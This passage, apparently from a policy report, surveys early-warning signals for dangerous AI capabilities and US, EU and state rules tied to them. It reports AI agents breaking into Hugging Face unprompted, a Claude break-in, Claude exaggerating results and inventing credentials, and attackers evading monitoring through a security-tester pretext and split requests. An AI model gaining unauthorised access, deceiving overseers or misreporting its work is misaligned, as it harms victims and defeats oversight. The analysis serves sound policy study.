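| Share of code contributions that Claude wrote, September 2026 | Over 90% | Treats trivial and important code alike |
| Code contributed per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level | More code is not the same as more progress |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude led, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings |
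| Speed of progress in capabilities | About 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 | Very uncertain |

A 45-fold increase in code is compatible with a twofold increase in progress. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Suppose writing code took up half of the research time and is now 45 times as fast. The research as a whole is then only 1.96 times as fast, because everything else, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results, takes as long as before. The half is an invented figure, but the same limit applies to any real one. Treating the code figures as a direct measure of research speed would therefore raise a false alarm.

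METR's estimate is the most useful for early warning because it concerns the speed of progress. If a safety buffer gave a company nine months at the old pace, it gives four and a half at twice the pace. Across METR's range, it would give between three and about seven months. A company that needs at least six months to prepare could not tell from this estimate whether its buffer is still long enough, and should probably assume it is not.

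Staff surveys are a weaker substitute. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Records of finished work are better, but outsiders see them only when a company chooses to publish them. Their figures also depend on how the company organises its work. If it starts giving Claude many small tasks that nobody bothered with before, Claude's share of the work will rise even if research gets no faster.

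### What companies learn from customers

Developers cannot read every conversation people have with a public model, and most customers would not want them to. Companies therefore use automated classifiers to flag suspicious conversations, and a small number of staff investigate the accounts behind them.

Serious misuse is hard to find because it is very rare. Suppose 10 conversations in a million come from someone planning an attack, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in a thousand. Out of a million conversations, it would flag nine real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones. Investigators would have to review more than 100 flagged conversations to find each attacker, and many of the harmless ones would belong to security professionals, whose work looks much like an attack.

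Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating a real attack. It first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards raised a false alarm and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

Another approach is to look for patterns across many conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method. Claude summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. Analysts can then see what people use the model for without reading the conversations. Anthropic used this method to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had looked like a violation.

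Clio can reveal a use that nobody thought to build a classifier for, which is the main thing observation adds to testing. To protect privacy, it does not show groups below a minimum size, so it would hide a lone person asking about a pathogen. Companies still need classifiers for rare, severe dangers.

AI companies publish some of their findings in threat reports. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. That November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a more ambitious operation, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of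 key decisions in each attack.

Tests had not clearly shown this ability. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, seven months before any model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The hackers could step in at the difficult points, so they did not need a model that could do everything alone. Testing the model by itself would have understated what it and the hackers could do together.

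The report also shows how people evade monitoring. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small requests that each looked harmless on its own. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or made up login details that did not work, so the 80% to 90% figure overstates how much of the work was useful.

Most of the activity in threat reports is less new. OpenAI's October 2025 report found that malicious users were mostly adding AI to familiar methods to work faster. Threat reports cover only the misuse that a company detected and decided to publish, so a rise in the number of cases may reflect better detection. They also arrive late. Anthropic took about two months to investigate the espionage campaign, alert victims and publish its account, and during that time other possible targets knew nothing about the method.

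### Attacks in the outside world

People outside AI companies have to infer how AI systems are being used from the harm that results. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collect reports of harm involving AI, largely from the news. These databases help people find kinds of harm that nobody had listed and check whether a new incident resembles an old one. Because the number of entries depends on what journalists cover, they are a poor measure of trends. A company that quietly repairs its systems after an attack will not appear in them unless a law requires it to report.

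Security agencies see more because victims come to them for help. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

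This warning came two to three months after the rise began. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the timing roughly fits AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. But attacks of a familiar kind do not require a model as good as Mythos Preview. The rise could equally mean that criminals had finally learned to use abilities that had existed in cheap models for some time.

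Japan's figures are more dramatic. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show how many. A single flaw in widely used software, or a break-in at one supplier with hundreds of clients, could also cause a sudden rise in reports.

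By mid-November, more than 100,000 new software flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and the security company VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which at first seems reassuring. Someone who watched only the number of flaws might have raised a false alarm, since defenders find many of them in order to fix them.

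But the total number of flaws is growing, so a steady share still means that attackers exploit more of them. If the share was about 1.4% in both years, attackers exploited roughly 1,400 of the flaws from 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. The figure for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had less time to use the most recent flaws. It counts flaws rather than victims, so it would not change if attackers used AI to exploit one old flaw against a thousand companies.

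It is hard to prove that AI was involved in a particular attack. A victim's records show which commands ran, but not whether a person or a model wrote them. Very fast activity or thousands of simultaneous actions suggest automation, but ordinary attack software is automated too. Even when AI was clearly involved, as at Hugging Face, the victim may not be able to tell which model was used or who was behind the attack. Nobody had ordered the Hugging Face attack, but the company assumed that someone had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model. Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered what had happened only because they compared the stolen credentials and because OpenAI had kept its agents' files.

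Knowing what caused a rise in attacks matters for early warning because the right response depends on the cause. If attackers are using a closed model, its developer can close their accounts and improve the model's safeguards. If they are using an open-weight model, neither step will help, and defenders have to fix their own systems. If the rise has nothing to do with AI, limits on AI models will not reduce it.

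### What open-weight models remove from view

Once a company has published a model's weights, people can run it on their own computers. The developer receives no conversations to review, cannot close an attacker's account, and may not know who has the model or how they have changed it. Nobody can produce a threat report about this use as Anthropic did for its espionage case. The number of downloads is usually public, but it does not show what people do with the model.

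Some use of open-weight models remains visible, because many people rent access to them from hosting companies instead of running them themselves. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that hackers working for the Russian government had used malicious software that relied on a language model to write its commands while it ran. The software used Hugging Face to reach the model, an open-weight one from the Chinese company Alibaba. A hosting company could in principle have noticed those requests, but not if the hackers had run the model on their own server.

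Hugging Face cited this privacy as one advantage of using GLM-5.2 for its investigation, since none of the attack data or stolen credentials left its systems. An attacker who runs the same model gets the same privacy. With these models, developers and governments lose the two sources that can give warning before an attack succeeds. They have to rely on tests of the published weights and on victims noticing that something is wrong.

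## How governments tie action to warning signs

Governments usually learn of a dangerous ability later than the company that built the model, and they take longer to respond. A new law can easily take a year, and at METR's current estimate, models' time horizon would double more than three times in that period. Policymakers therefore face a hard version of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They may delay useful technology needlessly if they act early on weak evidence, but if they wait for proof, an attack may happen first.

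One way to ease the dilemma is to make part of the decision in advance. Under an if-then rule, a government or company states which sign of danger it will look for and what it will do if that sign appears. People can then argue about the costs before a particular product launch depends on the answer, and they can prepare the action while they wait. A complete rule has five parts:

- The sign is what someone measures or watches for, such as a model's results on a cyber range.
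- The threshold is how strong the sign has to be, such as finishing the simulated attack in three of ten attempts.
- The verifier is the person or body that decides whether a model has reached the threshold.
- The action is what happens next, who has to do it and by when.
- The lifting condition is what has to be true before the action ends.

The last part is easy to neglect, but without it a company does not know what to fix, and officials may hesitate to raise an alarm they do not know how to end.

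Officials also need a way to act on unexpected evidence, such as the break-ins of summer 2026, because nobody can list every warning sign in advance.

### How sure to be before acting

The probability at which action becomes worthwhile depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability of a disaster if the government does nothing, L the loss from that disaster, C the cost of acting, and e the share of the expected loss that acting prevents. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting has an expected cost of C + (1 − e)pL, because the government and the company pay C whether or not the danger is real. Acting is therefore better when

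p > C / (eL).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster would cost $200 billion. Limiting a model to approved users for several months would cost $2 billion, mostly in lost sales and lost benefits to users, and would halve the expected loss. Then C/(eL) is 2/(0.5 × 200), or 2%. The restriction is worthwhile if the probability of a disaster is above 2%, even if a disaster is unlikely.

A disaster happens only if the model is dangerous and someone uses it to do great damage. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of leading to a disaster during those months, and a harmless one has none, then a 2% chance of disaster means a 40% chance that the model is dangerous. A less burdensome action is justified at a lower probability. The table compares each action with doing nothing.

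| Action | Cost | Share of expected loss prevented | Worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds | Worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert examination and a private warning to software makers | $50 million | 10% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Access for approved users only, for several months | $2 billion | 50% | 2% | 40% |

In the earlier example of two-step testing, four of 40 model versions were dangerous, and a benchmark used as a screening test with a medium trigger score flagged 90% of the dangerous versions and 20% of the harmless ones. A flagged version then has a one in three chance of being dangerous, which is easily enough to justify an expert examination but not the restriction. If the experts recognise 95% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, a version that both the test and the experts flag has an 83% chance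 of being dangerous, which is enough to justify either action.

The conclusion depends on these numbers, and nobody knows their true values to within a factor of ten. If the loss were $20 billion instead of $200 billion, the restriction would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were at least 20%. Even a model that was certainly dangerous would bring only a 5% chance, so the restriction would never be worthwhile. The formula also leaves out the damage a false alarm does to trust in the next warning, and the option of a short restriction while experts look for better evidence. It is most useful for showing that requiring the same level of proof for every action makes little sense.

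### The US order on hacking ability

The main federal rule in the United States is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had cancelled a signing in May because he disliked the draft, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way" of the country's lead in AI. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Both the draft and the final order ruled out such a model.

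*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

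A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model still in development meets the standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order does not authorise any licence or approval requirement, so it does not stop a developer from releasing the model even if the government finds something alarming.

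To improve preparedness, the order also directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to find and check software flaws and decide which to fix first. It told officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Project Glasswing had shown the need for these measures, since its reviewers found flaws much faster than developers could fix them.

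Officials completed the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline and began talks on next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the industry the framework covers.

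### Criticism of the order

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. But they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government.

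Liu also points out that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners, although these organisations get the most capable models first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could publish such criteria.

The order also uses a benchmark as its trigger, so it shares the problems of other benchmarks. Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training their models on its tasks, but it also prevents other researchers from finding faulty ones. The NSA employs skilled hackers, who may be better than most outside testers at drawing out a model's ability. The benchmark will need harder tasks as models improve, or it will become as uninformative as Cybench was by the time of Mythos Preview. The order tells agencies to maintain the tests, which allows them to replace old ones. It contains no trigger for biological weapons or for models that escape their developers' control.

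The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the framework could miss a dangerous model: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers. Of the three gaps, developers declining to take part is the hardest to close with voluntary rules. If the developers who take part build 80% of the dangerous models, and the benchmark flags 90% of those, the government learns of only 72%. Foreign developers of open-weight models have little reason to take part.

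Thirty days is also a short lead time, given how slowly developers fixed the flaws found through Project Glasswing. Defenders get more time while only trusted partners have a model, but the order sets no minimum length for that period. Because the government's access is tied to a planned release, the order does little about dangers during a company's own testing. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

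A later president can also withdraw the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in a 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. Companies and agencies may hesitate to spend years preparing for a rule that could disappear after an election.

### An alarm outside the framework

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and before the framework was finished, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from all users. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic attributed the ban to a report from security researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards so that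 the model could find software flaws and potentially exploit them.

Anthropic complied but disputed that the finding justified the action. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company calling the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a trick that gets past some safeguards but does not work for every kind of request. The government lifted the restrictions after about two and a half weeks. Fable 5 became widely available, while Mythos 5 returned only to government-approved US organisations.

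The government acted quickly, but the public could not know the threshold in advance or what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction. The end of the restriction does not show that the alarm was false, because Anthropic may have fixed the weakness by then. The alarm came from researchers' tests of the safeguards on a released model, not from a benchmark. A high score on a hacking test would not have revealed that the safeguards were weak.

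The same month, OpenAI temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. This was the second time in a few weeks that officials had influenced access to a model without a published rule. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such interventions affect companies' compliance with the voluntary framework. A company might take part to avoid a sudden ban, or stay out for fear that the government will use what it learns to impose one.

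### The industry accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed an accord on self-policing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn these steps into law.

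External audits could improve the evidence behind a warning, as Brundage and colleagues argue in their own proposal. But the steps apply at all times, and none sets out what a company should do when a model reaches a particular level of danger. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Others criticised the vague language. The companies were also already doing some of what they promised.

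Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. A definition could eventually affect which systems a law covers, but renaming AI provides no new warning of dangerous capabilities.

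### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act uses computing power as its first warning sign. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will reach it. This can give very early notice, because a company knows before training begins roughly how much computing power it will use.

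Computing power is a poor measure of danger because two models of the same size can differ greatly in hacking skill. The reasoning in the cost example implies that a poor warning sign is acceptable if it triggers only inexpensive actions. The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Those duties cost more than a notification but much less than a ban.

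The code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific steps. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code appeared, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter contains most of the parts of an early-warning system. A signatory divides each systemic risk into measurable levels based mainly on what models can do, including at least one level that its model has not yet reached. It estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. It also runs lighter tests at set points during the model's life.

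If the risk is unacceptable or will soon become so, the signatory must act before going further, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or not releasing it. The signatory also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards.

The main weakness is that each company chooses its own levels and decides what counts as acceptable, so two companies could treat equally dangerous models differently. The AI Office can question those choices. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

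The code also sets deadlines for a company's first report of a serious incident:

| Kind of incident | Deadline after the company learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, basic rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day deadline, but a reporting deadline can't make up for a company's failure to notice what its own models are doing. OpenAI did not link its agents to that attack until a week after it ended, so a report filed on the last permitted day would have arrived about 12 days after the attack.

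### California and New York

With no binding federal rule in place, California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's cutoff. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and explain how they apply the framework to new models.

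California leaves the choice of thresholds to the company, as the EU does. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries can cover unreleased models, which release-based rules miss, so they partly meet Clymer and colleagues' call for companies to tell governments about such models.

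New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same $500 million threshold for large developers and the same computing threshold for models. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon, conducting a cyberattack without proper human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

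The state opened its registration website on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The new oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), so it may have few people to judge a technical report quickly.

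Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For the smallest of the large developers, these are 0.2% and 0.6% of its $500 million annual revenue. The fines alone would not deter a company from keeping quiet about an incident that could prevent a product launch, though the damage to its reputation might.

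The definition of an incident is a larger problem for early warning. In both states, several categories require a death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although it was one of the clearest signs of danger that year. California also counts cases where a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. That could cover some near misses, but the developer is the first to judge whether the risk was great enough.

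The table summarises the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Sign | Action | Who judges first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Results on classified hacking tests | Government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA director | Framework complete, voluntary |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Training above 10^25 operations, then risk levels and serious incidents | Notification, evaluation, safeguards or limits on release, incident reports | Developer | Act in force, code voluntary |
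| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, then critical safety incidents | Public framework, risk summaries, report within 15 days or 24 hours | Developer | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training above 10^26 operations, then critical safety incidents | Registration, public framework, report within 72 hours | Developer | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The US order is the only rule in the table with a government-set threshold for dangerous ability, and the only one companies can ignore without a penalty. The binding laws are triggered by computing power, which is a weak indicator of ability, or by incidents, which often come too late to give early warning.

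### Proposals for the missing parts

The easiest improvement would probably be to require reports of near misses. US pilots can report unsafe events confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar system for AI could cover any case where a model gained unauthorised access to a real system, even if it did no damage. It would have covered Claude's break-in of January 2026, though Anthropic could have reported the break-in only after noticing it.

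The definition would have to be narrow. When Anthropic searched its old test records, only four of the millions flagged involved serious incidents. A regulator that asked for every suspicious record would struggle to find the important ones.

Reports also have to reach the people who can use them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of its Department of Financial Services. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, though Trump said he did not want to cooperate too much.

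Whistleblower protection lets outsiders receive warnings even when a company is unwilling to report them. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's code forbids signatories from retaliating against workers who inform the AI Office about systemic risks. But contractors and staff in other roles may see the danger first, and California's protection is narrower for them. Employees can also be mistaken, so a whistleblower's report is better grounds for opening an investigation than for blocking a model.

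Shared thresholds would make companies' results comparable and make it harder for a company to change its own threshold when a model approaches it. Stelling and colleagues' paired indicators for danger and safeguards could serve as a format for these thresholds. Regulators would again have to choose between secret and public tests. Liu's proposal for independent assessors is a reasonable compromise, particularly if the government publishes the general criteria and keeps only the tasks secret. In biology, no test yet has results that correspond closely enough to real danger for a regulator to set a numerical threshold.

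Emergency plans are the least developed part. A plan would name the officials who receive a warning, the legal powers they can use, and the companies and hospitals they have to call, and everyone involved would rehearse it. Without such a plan, the government banned foreign users in June through export controls that took two models away from everyone, including people using them to find and fix flaws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has suggested that the state could require an AI "kill switch". That would help with a model on a company's own servers but not with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

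Governments also disagree with some critics about how much to tell the public. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, and California has similar protections. Immediate publication could reveal an unfixed flaw to attackers, but complete secrecy prevents other companies, researchers and voters from learning anything. California plans to publish anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027. At the current pace, models' time horizon would double about three times between summaries, so an annual report can inform a legislature but comes too late to warn another developer. A short public notice within days, with technical details after developers have fixed the flaw, would warn others sooner while limiting what attackers learn.

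### The case against thresholds

The main objection is that thresholds slow down a useful technology to prevent harm that may never happen. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale that these laws describe, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. A government using the cost formula could justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough loss. The harm from delay is more immediate, because it deprives hospitals, scientists and defenders of better tools, and some officials fear that it would help China catch up. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, calls a voluntary framework "a workable starting point" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), but expects some disagreement about the length of the framework's 30-day review.

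The evidence supports this objection more for biological threats than for hacking. Active Site's laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for novices in 2025, so a rule banning models because of their virology scores would probably have been a serious mistake. Models have already broken into real companies, however, and the remaining uncertainty is how much damage they could do to well-defended targets.

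Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a critic of voluntary rules, told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong legal liability, regulation and changes to how companies compete would reduce the risks. A company has a reason to skip a test if it expects its competitors to skip it, but a binding rule puts about the same burden on all of them.

The objection about speculative harm is strongest against expensive actions that follow automatically from a benchmark score, but no rule now in force requires such actions. The objection is much weaker against inexpensive steps, such as notifying a government, reporting a near miss or letting experts examine a model for a few weeks. A developer can take these steps for a small fraction of the cost of training the model, and they produce the better evidence that sceptics want before a government restricts anything.
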